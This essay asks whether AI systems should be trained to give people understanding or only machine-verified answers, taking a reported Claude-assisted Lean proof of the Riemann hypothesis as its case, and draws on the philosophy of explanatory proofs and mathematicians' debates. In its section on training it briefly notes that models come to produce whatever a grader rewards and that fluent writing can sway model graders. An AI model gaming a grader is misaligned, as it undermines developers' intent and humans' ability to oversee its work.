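# Should AI systems be trained to give people understanding, or only verified answers?

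## A proof of the Riemann hypothesis that nobody could read

On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at the AI company Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, until then the most famous open problem in mathematics. He had found it working with Claude, Anthropic's AI model. Within a day other mathematicians had confirmed by computer that the proof was correct, although nobody, including Alpöge, could explain it from beginning to end. AI systems now produce answers that computers can verify but people cannot yet follow. This raises the question of whether developers should train these systems to help people understand what they find, or only to produce answers that pass a check.

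The zeta function is a function of complex numbers that encodes the primes. In 1859, Bernhard Riemann hypothesized that all its zeros, apart from the well-understood ones at −2, −4, −6 and so on, have real part exactly 1/2. If he was right, the number of primes up to any given size stays as close to its expected value as possible.

Alpöge posted a four-page note and a 14-part archive of computer code online, but no paper. *A Claimed Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Maier, 2026) reports that volunteers who unpacked the archive counted 175,187 files, about 17 million lines and some 819,000 theorems and lemmas, with no comments. *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (Williams, 2026) estimates that this is probably more code of this type than people have ever written by hand.

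The note gives only fragments of the mathematics. Alpöge traces the argument to a method of Sergei Stepanov's, which settled an analogue of the hypothesis for curves over finite fields. The method builds a polynomial that vanishes many times over at every point one wants to count. A polynomial's degree limits how often it can vanish, and therefore how many points there can be. Whole numbers have no obvious counterpart to this repeated vanishing. Alpöge credits Claude with the decisive idea of imitating it with a long chain of theta lifts (operations that carry highly symmetric functions from one setting to another), whose length grows with the square root of the length of the sum over primes. A number theorist can learn from this roughly where to look, but it is far too little to reconstruct the proof from. Maier reports that Alpöge wrote openly that he had not yet mastered large parts of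 the argument himself.

Alpöge had also drafted a prose version with Claude, which he did not release. In the note he gave its length as more than 250,000 pages, which surprised Thomas Bloom of the University of Manchester more than the claim of a proof did. A few days later Alpöge called the number a joke. *Human Mathematicians Can't Understand the AI Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Landymore, 2026) gives the real length as 60,000 pages. The account in a Taiwanese newspaper report, 自由時報's *黎曼猜想「25萬頁證明」竟是玩笑！Anthropic數學家道歉、澄清研究成果無誤* (2026), is less clear-cut. According to that report, Alpöge apologised for the joke and stood by the proof, but added that he had not made the pages up out of nothing and that they were too long-winded to serve as a proof document. At either length, putting the argument into ordinary language had not made it readable.

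### How a computer can confirm what nobody has read

Mathematicians normally write informal proofs, which are arguments in ordinary mathematical prose for other people to follow and check. To prove that the sum of two even numbers is even, one writes the numbers as 2*a* and 2*b* and notes that their sum is 2(*a* + *b*). The reader has to supply what "even" means, that *a* + *b* is also a whole number, and that multiplication distributes over addition. A formal proof includes every step, written in a logical language, so a program can check it without understanding what a number is.

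People and AI systems write such proofs in software called a proof assistant, which also checks them. Mathematicians mostly use Lean, which dates from 2013, according to the Simons Foundation's *From Trust to Verification* (2026). Lean's users have built a shared library of definitions and theorems called Mathlib, which Alpöge's code uses.

A proof assistant has a kernel, a small program that accepts or rejects each step of a proof by a fixed set of logical rules. Breitner (2026), one of Lean's developers, calls the kernel a "small trusted component" in *Riemann con leche*. It should reject a faulty step from Alpöge, Claude or the rest of Lean, so people only have to trust this small program. The kernel can have bugs too, so Lean's developers recommend also running a proof through several checkers written independently by other programmers.

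People do have to read the specification, the formal statement of what is to be proved. For the Riemann hypothesis it is very short, and it existed well before the proof. Loeffler and Stoll's *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean* (2025) presented a formal statement of the hypothesis as part of their work for Mathlib. The Lean text appears in *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), the log that Andrew Sutherland of MIT kept of his checks. In words, the statement is that for every complex number *s*, if the zeta function is zero at *s*, and *s* is not −2(*n* + 1) for any natural number *n*, and *s* is not 1, then the real part of *s* is 1/2. A mathematics student can compare that with a textbook. The proof takes up about 61 gigabytes in the form that the checkers read.

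On 21 November the volunteers and developers behind Lean and its library announced that they had "full confidence" in the proof. The Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) reports that the code passed the tests that separate a genuine Lean proof from a spurious one, and that several independent checkers accepted it. In Sutherland's log, one checker took just under 28 minutes on 80 processor threads, and another took a little over three minutes on 64. A person reading one line of the code every two seconds, forty hours a week, would take about four and a half years to read it all.

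The Riemann hypothesis has thus become a verified answer, meaning that a reliable procedure has confirmed it as correct, whether or not anyone understands why it is correct. Procedures that don't involve a kernel can also verify answers. For example, anyone can check two proposed factors of a 300-digit number by multiplying them, without knowing how someone found them. Checks outside mathematics are weaker, but a drug can similarly pass its clinical trials even if nobody knows how it works.

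The Lean and Mathlib communities ended their statement by looking forward to work explaining the new ideas in the proof. That work has begun. Luke Sernau and colleagues at Anthropic have produced a rewriting of about 76,000 lines, and there is an unfinished 265-page guide in prose. *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (Rubinstein, 2026) provides or links to both.

### Truth, trust and grasp

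People who ask an AI system a question may want a true answer, reasons to trust it, or an understanding of why it is true. Mathematicians have seldom had to distinguish these, because anyone who follows a good proof gets all three. In this case the three came separately, and nobody yet understands why the hypothesis is true.

Mathematicians had assumed for decades that the Riemann hypothesis is true, and thousands of published results take it as a premise. If Claude had only replied that the hypothesis is true, it would have been right, but number theorists would have learned nothing. They needed grounds for the claim, and the formal check supplied those in a day. Konstantin Kakaes of *Quanta Magazine* had foreseen the order of events. *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* (Torres, 2026) summarizes his report, in which he expected that if the code passed its checks,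 mathematicians would probably accept the proof before anyone understood it.

People trust a result because a kernel has checked it, but also because referees have read it, other laboratories have repeated the experiment, or its author has a long record of being right. The Clay Mathematics Institute, which offers a million dollars for a solution, takes longer than Lean to accept one. According to 自由時報, it requires that a solution stand for at least two years in a qualifying publication and win general acceptance among mathematicians.

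To understand a result is to grasp why it is true, which a person shows by explaining it, adapting the argument and using it on new problems. Philosophers disagree about what this grasp consists of, but it is fairly easy to recognise whether anyone has these abilities. In a March interview that Williams quotes, Terence Tao of the University of California, Los Angeles, had explained why number theorists cared about understanding in this case. They prize problems like the Riemann hypothesis partly because they expect a solution to require a new type of mathematics, or a new connection between areas that had seemed separate. Alpöge's proof may well contain one, but it is too long and rough for anyone to tell so far.

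Two other releases of 20 November show that how far a proof can be trusted is independent of how well people understand it. In *Unforced Euler singularity, unforced Navier-Stokes singularity, and the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, Tao (2026) ranked three AI-assisted proofs from that day by how "digested" they were, meaning how far each had been turned from a correct but opaque proof into ideas that people can learn and reuse. A readable proof that the equations for an ideal fluid can break down in finite time came first. A similar result for the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe fluids with viscosity, came second because its general strategy is clear but the paper still needs proper writing. Alpöge's proof of the Riemann hypothesis came last. All three have been formalised in Lean, so the ranking reflects how much of each argument people have been able to take in rather than how far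 it has been verified by machine.

That same day, Ravi Vakil of Stanford University posted a 940-page draft proof of the hypothesis that Alessandro Maria Masullo had written without AI. About eight hours later, Torres reports, Vakil added that several people had written to him about problems they had found in the draft with the help of AI models. Masullo's manuscript, by contrast, is legible, in that specialists can follow and check it. They did, and the problems they found gave them reason not to trust it.

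How much someone needs to understand the proof depends on what they want to do with the result. A programmer may use Gary Miller's test for prime numbers, which is guaranteed to work if a generalised form of the hypothesis is true. Alpöge's code also proves that form, so the programmer has the fact they need and good grounds for believing it. A number theorist who hopes to extend the argument to wider families of functions, which it does not cover, needs to know how the proof works.

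### What training rewards

A model such as Claude is a mathematical function with an enormous quantity of adjustable numbers. Developers first set these numbers by having the model predict text, most of it written by humans. Later they train it by reward. The model attempts a task many times, a grader scores each attempt, and an algorithm shifts the numbers slightly to make attempts like the high-scoring ones more likely. Over many rounds, the model comes to produce whatever the grader scores highly, even if that differs a little from what the developers wanted.

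Much of the difficulty therefore lies in grading, which is easy when the answer can be checked. If a model writes a proof of a formal statement in Lean, the kernel checks it without any person reading it. Ordinary proofs are much shorter than Alpöge's and usually take seconds to check, so a developer can score vast numbers of attempts. The result is also hard to influence. Yates (2026), in *AI may have helped solve the most famous problem in maths*, calls the Lean check far more stringent than asking another language model whether an argument looks convincing, and a grader that fluent writing can sway is poorly suited to training.

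No such grader is readily available for understanding. To score an explanation by how much a reader understands from it, someone has to find readers, give them time, and test them on a new problem without help. Readers also differ, and a student won't follow an explanation that works for a specialist in automorphic forms.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a long-standing advocate of AI safety, argued that the methods behind the proof should generalise to "make AI very good at anything you can definitely test". *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reproduces his comment. He worried that AI research is testable in this way. If he is right about the methods, progress will also be uneven, fastest where a test exists and slower where people would have to judge.

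A kernel accepts or rejects a proof regardless of its length, order or clarity. It ignores comments, so a model rewarded only for acceptance gains nothing by writing them. This incentive does not establish why Alpöge's code came out as it did. He was in a hurry to publish, and he has since conceded, as 自由時報 reports, that the code is full of redundant material he should have tidied.

Alignment is the effort to make AI systems pursue what people actually want from them. The training target is what a system is rewarded for producing during training. Alignment can fail because a system behaves badly, but it can also fall short because the training target covers only part of what people want. A target of verified answers covers whether the answers are true and whether people can trust them, but not whether people understand them. That understanding may or may not come as a by-product.

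When a reliable procedure can already confirm an AI system's answers, should developers also train the system to help people understand them, or reward it only for verified answers? Few people deny that understanding is worth having. They disagree about whether training should aim at it, given that measuring understanding takes a lot of work and effort spent on explanation may leave less for finding further answers.

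One position is that understanding is the goal of inquiry and answers are only a proxy for it, so training on answers alone aims at the wrong thing. Another is that a verified answer is enough, since people or other AI systems can work out the explanation later. The third is that people must understand AI's work to oversee it, so an answer they can't understand is a safety problem even when it is correct.

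## What it is to understand a proof

These three positions depend on the difference between having a proof of a theorem and understanding why the theorem is true. Philosophers have studied that difference mostly through small examples, where anyone can read every line of the proof and the only question is what the reader gains from it. Lange (2016), in *Explanatory Proofs and Beautiful Proofs*, uses an example that needs only a pocket calculator.

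The digits 1 to 9 form a square on a calculator keypad, with 7, 8 and 9 in the top row and 1, 2 and 3 in the bottom one. Keying in the three digits of any row, column or main diagonal in order, and then again in reverse, produces a "calculator number". The bottom row gives 123321, and the left column, read upwards, gives 147741. Each of the eight lines can be read in two directions, so there are 16 calculator numbers, and all of them are divisible by 37.

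Sixteen divisions prove the claim: 123321 is 37 × 3,333, 147741 is 37 × 3,993, and so on. The proof is complete, but most people who work through it will still wonder why 37 divides every number on the list.

An unsigned note in *The Mathematical Gazette* pointed out the pattern in 1986, and a later article there, "No Coincidence", gave a proof by algebra. Every line on the keypad has evenly spaced digits. They change by 1 along a row, by 3 along a column, and by 2 or 4 along a diagonal. One can therefore write them as *a*, *a* + *d* and *a* + 2*d*, where *d* is the step, and the calculator number is

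100000*a* + 10000(*a* + *d*) + 1000(*a* + 2*d*) + 100(*a* + 2*d*) + 10(*a* + *d*) + *a*.

Collecting the terms gives 111111*a* + 12210*d*, which equals 1221(91*a* + 10*d*). Since 1221 is 33 × 37, the number is divisible by 37 whatever *a* and *d* are. For 123321, both are 1, and the formula gives 1221 × 101.

A proof assistant would accept either proof, but philosophers call only the algebraic one explanatory, meaning that it shows why the theorem is true as well as that it is true.

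Working mathematicians draw the same distinction. Lange takes another pair of proofs from the mathematician Paul Zeitz. Someone picks a number *p* at random between 0 and 1, builds a coin that lands heads with probability *p*, and tosses it 2,000 times. Every possible number of heads, from 0 to 2,000, is equally likely. A page of integration, with much cancelling at the end, proves this, but Zeitz complained that it "magically produced" the answer. He preferred to imagine deciding each toss by picking another random number between 0 and 1 and calling it heads if it is smaller than *p*. The number of heads then depends only on where *p* ranks among 2,001 random numbers, and every rank is equally likely.

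### What makes a proof explanatory

In 1978 the philosopher Mark Steiner proposed that an explanatory proof depends on a "characterising property", which singles out something in the theorem from a family of similar things. As D'Alessandro describes the view in *Explanation in Mathematics*, the proof must also be deformable, meaning that varying the property and rerunning the argument should give a proof of a related theorem.

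The algebraic proof does well on both counts. Let the family be all six-digit palindromes, numbers that read the same in both directions, and call the first three digits *x*, *y* and *z*. Any such number is a multiple of 37 plus 27(*x* + *z* − 2*y*). The bracket is zero exactly when the three digits are evenly spaced, and otherwise it is too small for 37 to divide, so the palindromes divisible by 37 are exactly those with even spacing. The proof can also be deformed. Suppose a keypad had lines of four evenly spaced digits, giving numbers such as 12344321. The same regrouping yields 1111(10001*a* + 1110*d*), so all of those numbers are divisible by 1111, a result the case check does not suggest.

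But much of that success comes from the choice of family. Among six-digit numbers, many multiples of 37 have no evenly spaced digits. Steiner left "family" undefined, and D'Alessandro reports wide agreement that Steiner's account fails as a general theory. Lange objects that people can tell from a proof's details whether it explains its theorem, without asking what else the same scheme would prove. A reader of the algebra seems to see why 37 appears before thinking about lines of four digits.

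Philip Kitcher looked at whole bodies of knowledge rather than single proofs. According to his theory, as described in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Mathematical Explanation* (2008), people understand more when they can derive many facts using the same few patterns of argument. The best set of derivations balances using few patterns, being strict about what counts as an instance of each, and reaching many conclusions. A proof explains its theorem if it follows a pattern from that set.

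The algebraic proof looks promising here too, because it follows a familiar pattern. Writing a number out by its digits, regrouping and looking for a common factor also proves the school rules for divisibility by 3, 9 and 11. But the case check also follows a pattern, "list the cases and test each one", which works for any claim about finitely many numbers. Kitcher's requirement that patterns be strict should rule out such catch-all patterns, but then the verdict depends on how strict a pattern has to be.

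Johannes Hafner and Paolo Mancosu found a harder case in research mathematics, involving real closed fields, which are number systems whose basic algebra matches that of the real numbers. Mathematicians can prove many theorems about these fields by proving each theorem for the real numbers and then using a general principle to extend it to all the others. In a 1979 book, Gregory Brumfiel refused to use this shortcut, arguing that such proofs "might logically prove a result, but they do not explain it". Hafner and Mancosu showed that applying Kitcher's theory to the available methods leads to conclusions that conflict with judgements like Brumfiel's. Jamie Tappenden, who is sympathetic to Kitcher, concludes that it matters whether the patterns are deep or fruitful, not how many there are. That sounds right, but accepting it means giving up the attempt to settle the matter by counting.

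A similar idea to Kitcher's has recently come from programming. Letovsky (2026), in *Proofs, Programs, and Comprehensibility*, suggests that one obvious measure of how comprehensible a proof is would be its length, not counting anything in a shared library of definitions and theorems. This often fits experience, since few people would choose the 17 million lines of Alpöge's code over the 76,000-line rewrite. But length can mislead. In Lean, one can list the 16 calculator numbers and settle them all with the single command "decide", which makes the software work out each case. The proof is very short, but the reader learns nothing about 37 from it. Letovsky allows that there may be other criteria.

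Lange's own account, first set out in *Aspects of Mathematical Explanation* (2014), starts from the fact that some theorems have a striking feature, such as a symmetry, an unexpected simplicity, or a property shared by many cases. On his view, someone who asks why such a theorem is true wants a proof that uses a feature of the same kind in the problem. The result about Zeitz's coin is strikingly symmetrical, since every number of heads is equally likely, and his preferred proof derives this from the symmetry among 2,001 random numbers.

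The striking feature of the calculator numbers is their unity, in that all 16 share a factor. Checking them case by case only makes this look more like a coincidence, because it deals with each number separately. The algebraic proof starts from another property they share, which is that their digits are evenly spaced because they come from lines on the keypad. Lange adds that the shared property must be a genuine similarity, which rules out "being 123321 or 321123 or 147741" and so on through the list. Without this condition, one could turn the case check into an explanation by rewording it.

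The account also allows for degrees of explanation. For example, the product of three consecutive whole numbers is always divisible by 6. One proof checks 1 × 2 × 3 and then shows that if one product in the series is divisible by 6, so is the next. It treats every case alike except the first, so Lange places it somewhere between an explanation and a proof with no explanatory power. A better proof uses the fact that any three consecutive numbers include at least one even number and exactly one multiple of 3.

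Of the three accounts, Lange's fits the calculator numbers most closely, as expected, since he chose the example. He concedes in the 2014 paper that few examples of the distinction have won wide acceptance, so all these theories rest on fairly few cases. D'Alessandro objects that, on Lange's view, it makes no sense to ask for an explanation of a result with nothing striking about it, yet people sometimes discover a deep reason for a fact that had seemed ordinary.

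### The case against explanatory proofs

Readers can disagree about whether a proof is explanatory, which gives sceptics room to object. Michael Resnik and David Kushner argued in 1987 that whether a proof counts as explanatory depends on the context.

The calculator numbers partly support them. A reader may accept that the digits matter because they are evenly spaced, but still want to know why the common factor is 37 and not, say, 41. The algebraic proof doesn't help much, because 37 appears only at the end, when someone factorises 1221. A different proof helps more. A calculator number is 1,000 times its first half plus its second half, and the second half is the first half reversed. It is therefore 999 times the first half, plus the sum of the two halves. When the digits are evenly spaced, that sum is always 222 times the middle digit, as in 123 + 321 = 444. Both 999 and 222 are multiples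 of 111, which is 3 × 37, so every calculator number is a multiple of 37. Which proof explains more depends on what the reader wants to know.

Mark Zelcer went further in 2013 and argued that proofs do not explain anything in the scientific sense. In D'Alessandro's summary of the argument, scientific explanations go with predictions, make events less surprising and add to what people know, and every natural fact presumably has one. Zelcer finds none of this in mathematics. Theorems are necessary truths, so in his view they can't surprise anyone, and some of them have no explanation. When mathematicians call a proof explanatory, they may only be praising its style as clear, satisfying or useful for teaching.

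The example gives some reason to resist this. Whether or not the factor of 37 is necessary, it surprises people, and the algebra removes the surprise. The algebra also lets people make something very like a prediction, which a purely stylistic merit would not allow. No line on the keypad gives 135531, but 1, 3 and 5 are evenly spaced, so anyone who has followed the proof can tell before dividing that 37 is a factor (135531 = 37 × 3,663).

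Zelcer also thinks that mathematicians seldom talk about explanation or attach much importance to it. D'Alessandro calls this indefensible. In the fifth century Proclus was already criticising Euclid's proof that the angles of a triangle add up to two right angles. The proof extends one side to create an exterior angle, and Proclus objected that a triangle has that sum whether or not anyone extends its side. A public collaboration that Terence Tao proposed in 2015 set out to explain why a certain infinite sum was exactly zero, as numerical work had suggested.

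In *A Noetic Account of Explanation in Mathematics*, D'Alessandro and Lehet accept that explanation is relative to an interest but don't conclude, as Zelcer does, that it is a matter of style. They base their account on understanding. A proof is explanatory, they argue, if it can meet an "explanatory objective", a demand for a particular kind of insight. They treat the accounts of Steiner, Kitcher and Lange as descriptions of different objectives, all legitimate. Someone may want to know what a result depends on, how it connects with the rest of mathematics, or why it isn't a coincidence. People choose their objectives, but they can be wrong about whether a proof meets them, because that is a matter of fact.

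The two also mention the Riemann hypothesis. A number theorist who wants a geometric reason for it would not get one from analytic number theory, even if the analysis led to a good proof. If this is right, nobody can grade how well a proof explains without first settling whose question it is supposed to answer.

### Understanding as a set of abilities

If a proof is explanatory because of what it does for a reader, we need to know what the reader gains from it. Checking the steps is not enough for understanding. *Mathematical Understanding* (Avigad, 2026) quotes Henri Poincaré's observation that most people also want to know why the steps come in one order rather than another, and do not think they have understood while the steps still seem to them "engendered by caprice".

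Avigad proposes that to understand a piece of mathematics is to have certain abilities. If teachers are asked what they mean by saying that a student understands complex analysis, they will probably describe the problems the student can solve and the theorems the student can apply. For a proof, the abilities include justifying each step and finding the proof and others like it. Avigad deliberately leaves aside how a brain, a program or a research community comes to have these abilities, so his account can apply to all three.

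An obvious objection is that people can acquire abilities by drill. A pupil could memorise 1221(91*a* + 10*d*) and put numbers into it without knowing where it came from. Education researchers similarly distinguish procedural knowledge, the ability to carry out calculations, from conceptual knowledge, which lets a student cope with unfamiliar problems. Avigad replies that a fuller description of the abilities can account for this difference, since they include abilities such as seeing an analogy between two areas or carrying out a high-level strategy. The pupil who memorised the formula has one narrow ability and lacks the others.

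Yacin Hamami and Rebecca Morris describe the abilities that matter for proofs. On their view, as Avigad summarises it, a person understands a proof by seeing it as the product of a rational plan and being able to reconstruct how someone following that plan would arrive at it. The plan behind the algebraic proof is easy to recover. One looks for something all the keypad lines have in common, finds the even spacing, writes it in symbols, and then separates the *a* terms from the *d* terms to see whether both contain 37. A reader who misses this plan can still confirm that 111111 is 91 × 1221, but won't see how anyone would think to look for that factor. Number theorists are in a similar position with Alpöge's proof, since they have only the outline of a plan and cannot yet work out the steps from it.

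The best-known general account of this kind is Alison Hills's, which covers morality and science as well as mathematics. She calls understanding why something is so a form of "cognitive control". Queloz and Beckmann (2026) sum it up in *A Polyphonic Conception of AI Understanding* as a cluster of abilities that express mastery of the relationship between a fact and the reasons for it. On Hills's account, someone who understands why the calculator numbers are divisible by 37 can follow another person's explanation and give one in their own words. They can also work from the reason to the result and back again, and do the same for a similar case.

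How much someone knows about a subject is a poor guide to whether they understand a particular result in it. Matthew Inglis and Juan Pablo Mejía-Ramos hold that to understand something is to have a well-organised mental framework for it, a "schema", in long-term memory. D'Alessandro and Lehet object that a reader who has followed the algebraic proof understands why 37 divides calculator numbers, yet still knows almost nothing else about them. Mathematicians who study map colouring, by contrast, have extensive and well-organised knowledge of it but still cannot say why four colours are always enough.

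### Why understanding is hard to pass on

If a trustworthy friend says that all 16 calculator numbers are divisible by 37, the listener knows it too. Philosophers call this testimony, and people get most of what they know from it. The listener can tell others, who can pass it on, and none of them has to repeat the divisions as long as the first person did them properly. A programmer who relies on a theorem from number theory is at the end of such a chain.

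The friend can also tell the listener that 37 divides the numbers because their digits are evenly spaced. The listener now has a true belief about why the result holds, from a good source. On Hills's account they still don't understand why it holds, because they couldn't get from even spacing to 37 and would have to guess what happens with four digits. Understanding consists in being able to use the reason, and the friend's assertion only gives them another sentence to believe. In this respect understanding is like swimming, which nobody learns just by believing what a swimmer tells them.

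Even a complete proof may not give someone understanding. D'Alessandro and Lehet point out that someone can know a proof that unifies several results without noticing that it does, and so miss the explanation they were looking for. A good teacher can make a learner much more likely to see the point, by choosing the right example or asking a question at the right moment, but the learner still has to see it themselves.

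Other philosophers think this separates understanding too sharply from knowledge. Paulina Sliwa argues that understanding why something is so is just knowing why it is so, and that people can learn this from others as they learn anything else. Someone who agrees can say that the friend's listener does understand, a little, why 37 divides the numbers. The listener still can't answer the further question of how even spacing leads to a factor of 37, but the friend could tell them that too.

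This reply is quite persuasive for the calculator numbers. The argument takes a few lines, and a listener comfortable with school algebra may understand it almost as soon as they hear it. But it works because the listener already has the skills to use what the friend says. A child who has not learned algebra could hear the same words and trust them completely, but be unable to use them. The longer a proof is, and the less familiar its ideas are, the more of this preparation it requires. Whichever side is right about the word "understanding", people can pass on a verified answer in a sentence, but passing on the ability to explain and adapt it usually takes much longer.

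### How to tell whether someone has understood

The ability accounts differ in emphasis, but they agree closely enough about what someone who understands a proof can do that those abilities can be tested. The table lists questions about the calculator numbers that someone who understood the algebraic proof should be able to answer unaided.

| Ability | Question | Good answer |
|---|---|---|
| Explain the result in one's own words | Why does 37 divide all 16 numbers? | The digits on every line are evenly spaced, and that forces a factor of 1221, which is 33 × 37. |
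| Judge a new case | Does 37 divide 135531? | Yes, because 1, 3 and 5 are evenly spaced. |
| Say what would make the result fail | What if the middle digit of 123 were 3, giving 133331? | It fails. The change adds 10,010, which is not a multiple of 37. |
| Adapt the argument | What do numbers like 12344321 have in common? | They are all divisible by 1111, by the same regrouping. |
| Reconstruct the plan | Why write the digits with *a* and *d*? | To put into symbols what all the lines share. |

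A person who has seen only the case check could answer the questions about 135531 and 133331 with two more divisions. A tester therefore has to ask for the reason as well as the answer, or take the calculator away. Transfer tests, which give people new problems to solve without AI after they have worked with it, need the same precaution.

Testers can seldom ask about everything, but with people they usually don't need to, because someone who can explain a thing can generally also make predictions about it and spot mistakes. Queloz and Beckmann argue that inferring one ability from another is much less safe with large language models, in which many parallel mechanisms of uneven reliability contribute to each output. If they are right, a model that explains a proof well may still fail on a small variation of it, so testers would have to check each ability separately.

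Inglis and Mejía-Ramos count something as understood only once it is in long-term memory. D'Alessandro finds that implausible, since people can surely understand something for a while and then lose that understanding. A student who answers all five questions immediately after reading the proof may be unable to answer any of them a month later, so a tester has to decide which result to count.

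## The view that understanding is the goal and answers only stand in for it

Mathematicians who put understanding first often begin with *On proof and progress in mathematics*, a 1994 essay by William Thurston, an American geometer and Fields medallist. To find out what mathematicians accomplish, Thurston asked how they "advance human understanding of mathematics". He refused to start from the question "How do mathematicians prove theorems?" because, he argued, anyone who starts there assumes that there is one settled practice of proof and that progress consists of proving theorems.

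Thurston wrote that people who are new to computers sometimes print out the first 10,000 primes, then find that they wanted understanding rather than a collection of answers. He explained the controversy over the four-colour theorem in the same way. In 1976 Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken used a massive computation to prove that four colours are enough for any map. Thurston thought people objected because they wanted to understand a proof as well as know that the theorem was true, and that the controversy had little to do with doubts about the theorem or the proof.

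Thurston was also defending his own work, which later readers often forget, according to *Mathematical Illustration* (2026). In 1993, Arthur Jaffe and Frank Quinn had called for a clearer line between speculation and proof. One of their examples was Thurston's geometrisation theorem, a major insight that he had published without a full proof. In his reply, Thurston wanted mathematicians to take more care with their proofs, not to lower their standards. He also thought formalising mathematics by computer was very worthwhile, although formal proofs were still out of reach.

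In *Response to comments on "Theoretical mathematics"*, Jaffe and Quinn answered that Thurston's choice of questions had steered the discussion away from reliability. Thurston had cited Andrew Wiles's proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, which experts believed because of its main ideas long before anyone could check the details. Jaffe and Quinn pointed out that the details were still inconclusive in December 1993, and Wiles needed most of another year to repair a gap. They also thought that the understanding Thurston described was enough to appreciate a subject, but that people usually need the written proof to develop it. A formal check can now remove the kind of doubt that Wiles's argument faced, but it doesn't provide the understanding that Thurston thought people wanted from Appel and Haken's proof.

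### How Thurston emptied a field

Thurston also used his own work to show how proving many theorems quickly can damage a subject. Early in his career he proved a series of major results about foliations, which divide a space into layers, like the pages of a book. Within a couple of years, mathematicians were leaving the subject and advising others to stay out because Thurston was "cleaning it out", even though plenty of interesting questions remained. He blamed his papers, which relied on background that few readers had, and a system of credit in which people needed theorems of their own to prove.

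When he moved on to three-dimensional spaces, he sent lecture notes about his ways of thinking to a mailing list that grew to about 1,200 people, and was slow to publish the proofs he had. Others found their own proofs, and by the time of the essay the subject was thriving. These are one man's recollections of two fields that differed in other ways, so they can't establish what caused what. But they do describe two separate problems. Clearer papers would have helped a student who couldn't get into the theory of foliations, but not one who stayed away because there seemed to be no theorems left to claim.

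### The medallists' argument

By 2026 AI systems were producing theorems much faster than Thurston had. On 11 September Tao (2026), in *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics*, published a declaration that he had signed with 24 other winners of the Fields Medal. Their central argument has four steps:

1. The primary goal of mathematical research is conceptual understanding and insight. Solving problems is "only a tool and proxy" for it.
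2. The proxy worked because people could solve a famous problem only by gaining new insight, which other mathematicians then discussed, simplified and eventually put into textbooks.
3. AI systems can now solve such problems without anyone gaining the insight.
4. A solution therefore no longer shows that anybody understands more, and whoever rewards solutions no longer rewards insight.

Collas (2026), a mathematician at Kyoto University, puts the first step more bluntly, calling human understanding the product of mathematical work and theorems the residue.

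The medallists write that a solution was "a certain sign of new insights", but they don't fully explain why. In *After Math* (2026), the philosophers De Toffoli and Duede explain that no mathematician could produce an enormously complicated proof without first grasping some of the ideas that made the theorem true. The Simons Foundation's *Fields Medalist Terence Tao on Artificial Intelligence and Why We Do Math* (2026) reports a talk in which Tao made a similar point. He said that mathematicians used to let outcomes speak for themselves, and that this worked until people found a way to "automate outcomes without process".

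The second step is only roughly true. Sixteen divisions settle the question about calculator numbers without any insight, and people have always proved some things by brute calculation. The step is most plausible for problems that nobody had solved for a century or more, since the known methods had presumably failed on them. The third step also needs care. If Alpöge's proof contains a new idea, the solution is still a sign that there is something to learn, but no longer a sign that anyone has learned it.

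The medallists also argue that solutions can do harm. They often give students problems mainly to develop their skills, and they fear that producing "true/false" statements ever faster could "destroy fertile ground". Thurston's experience with foliations lends this fear some support, but it is a single case. The medallists see a similar threat in other professions, where years of training have developed understanding and the ability to ask new questions as well as turned out a product.

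The economist Tyler Cowen shares some of this worry. In *The mathematicians rebel against AI* (2026), he says that fewer economists may carry the basic insights of their subject in their heads once they can get the right answer instantly from an AI. He still thinks AI will benefit economics enormously. He also objects that the medallists give no argument for their claim that the people who control the technology will largely determine whether it helps or destroys the field. Any demand about how AI is trained depends on something like that claim, because it assumes that developers' choices make a difference.

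### Why Timothy Gowers declined to sign

Timothy Gowers, who won the Fields Medal in 1998, agreed with much of the declaration but didn't sign it. *Why I didn't sign the Fields medallists' letter* (Gowers, 2026) begins with a story that supports the medallists' view. At about 11, he tried to prove Fermat's Last Theorem, which for cubes means that no cube is the sum of two others. He wrote out the differences between successive cubes, hoping to see why none was a cube. The cubes 1, 8, 27, 64 and 125 differ by 7, 19, 37 and 61. The differences between those numbers are 12, 18 and 24, which in turn differ by 6 and 6. He found that taking differences repeatedly for the *n*th powers always leads to a constant row of *n*!, which for cubes is 3 × 2 × 1 = 6. This never gave him a proof of the theorem, but when he later studied difference sequences, he understood them much better because he had discovered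 them himself.

Gowers couldn't accept the claim that solving problems is only a proxy for understanding. He had argued 25 years earlier that mathematicians lie on a spectrum, from those who mainly want to solve problems and value understanding as a means to that, to those who mainly want understanding and value problems as a way to reach it. He thinks mathematics has benefited from having both, and he didn't want to tell a large number of mathematicians, himself included, that their temperament was wrong. He also worried that the community might become bitterly divided.

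This objection to the first step of the medallists' argument is a good one if they meant to describe what all mathematicians want. It doesn't affect the other steps, because someone who solves problems for the sake of solving them can still agree that an AI's solution may leave nobody understanding more. But if mathematicians do have different goals, the purpose of mathematics isn't enough to justify a demand on AI developers. Anyone making such a demand has to say what understanding is good for, and for whom.

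Gowers suspected that most of the signatories cared more about the community's collective understanding than about what individuals understand. He had already considered the loss of that collective understanding in *Thoughts about the Leiden Declaration*, written in July. If a pandemic killed every mathematician and nobody else, the literature would survive, but nobody would know what to do with it, and reviving the subject would take decades. He fears that AI could have a similar effect more slowly, if people no longer have a reason to spend years becoming experts. *W. P. Thurston and French mathematics* (2019) quotes Thurston's related view that mathematics exists only in a living community that spreads understanding.

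### Mathematicians have rewarded theorems too

M. Levent Doğan, a postdoctoral researcher in Munich, found the declaration unsatisfying for a different reason. His essay appears in Proofs and Prompts' *Two responses to "A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics"* (2026), next to one by Timothy Nguyen of Google DeepMind, who considers understanding "in some sense, a luxury". Doğan agrees with the medallists that mathematics is about understanding, but points out that departments count papers and citations, and journals compete for results. He finds it strange that mathematicians build institutions that reward output and then blame machines for producing it efficiently.

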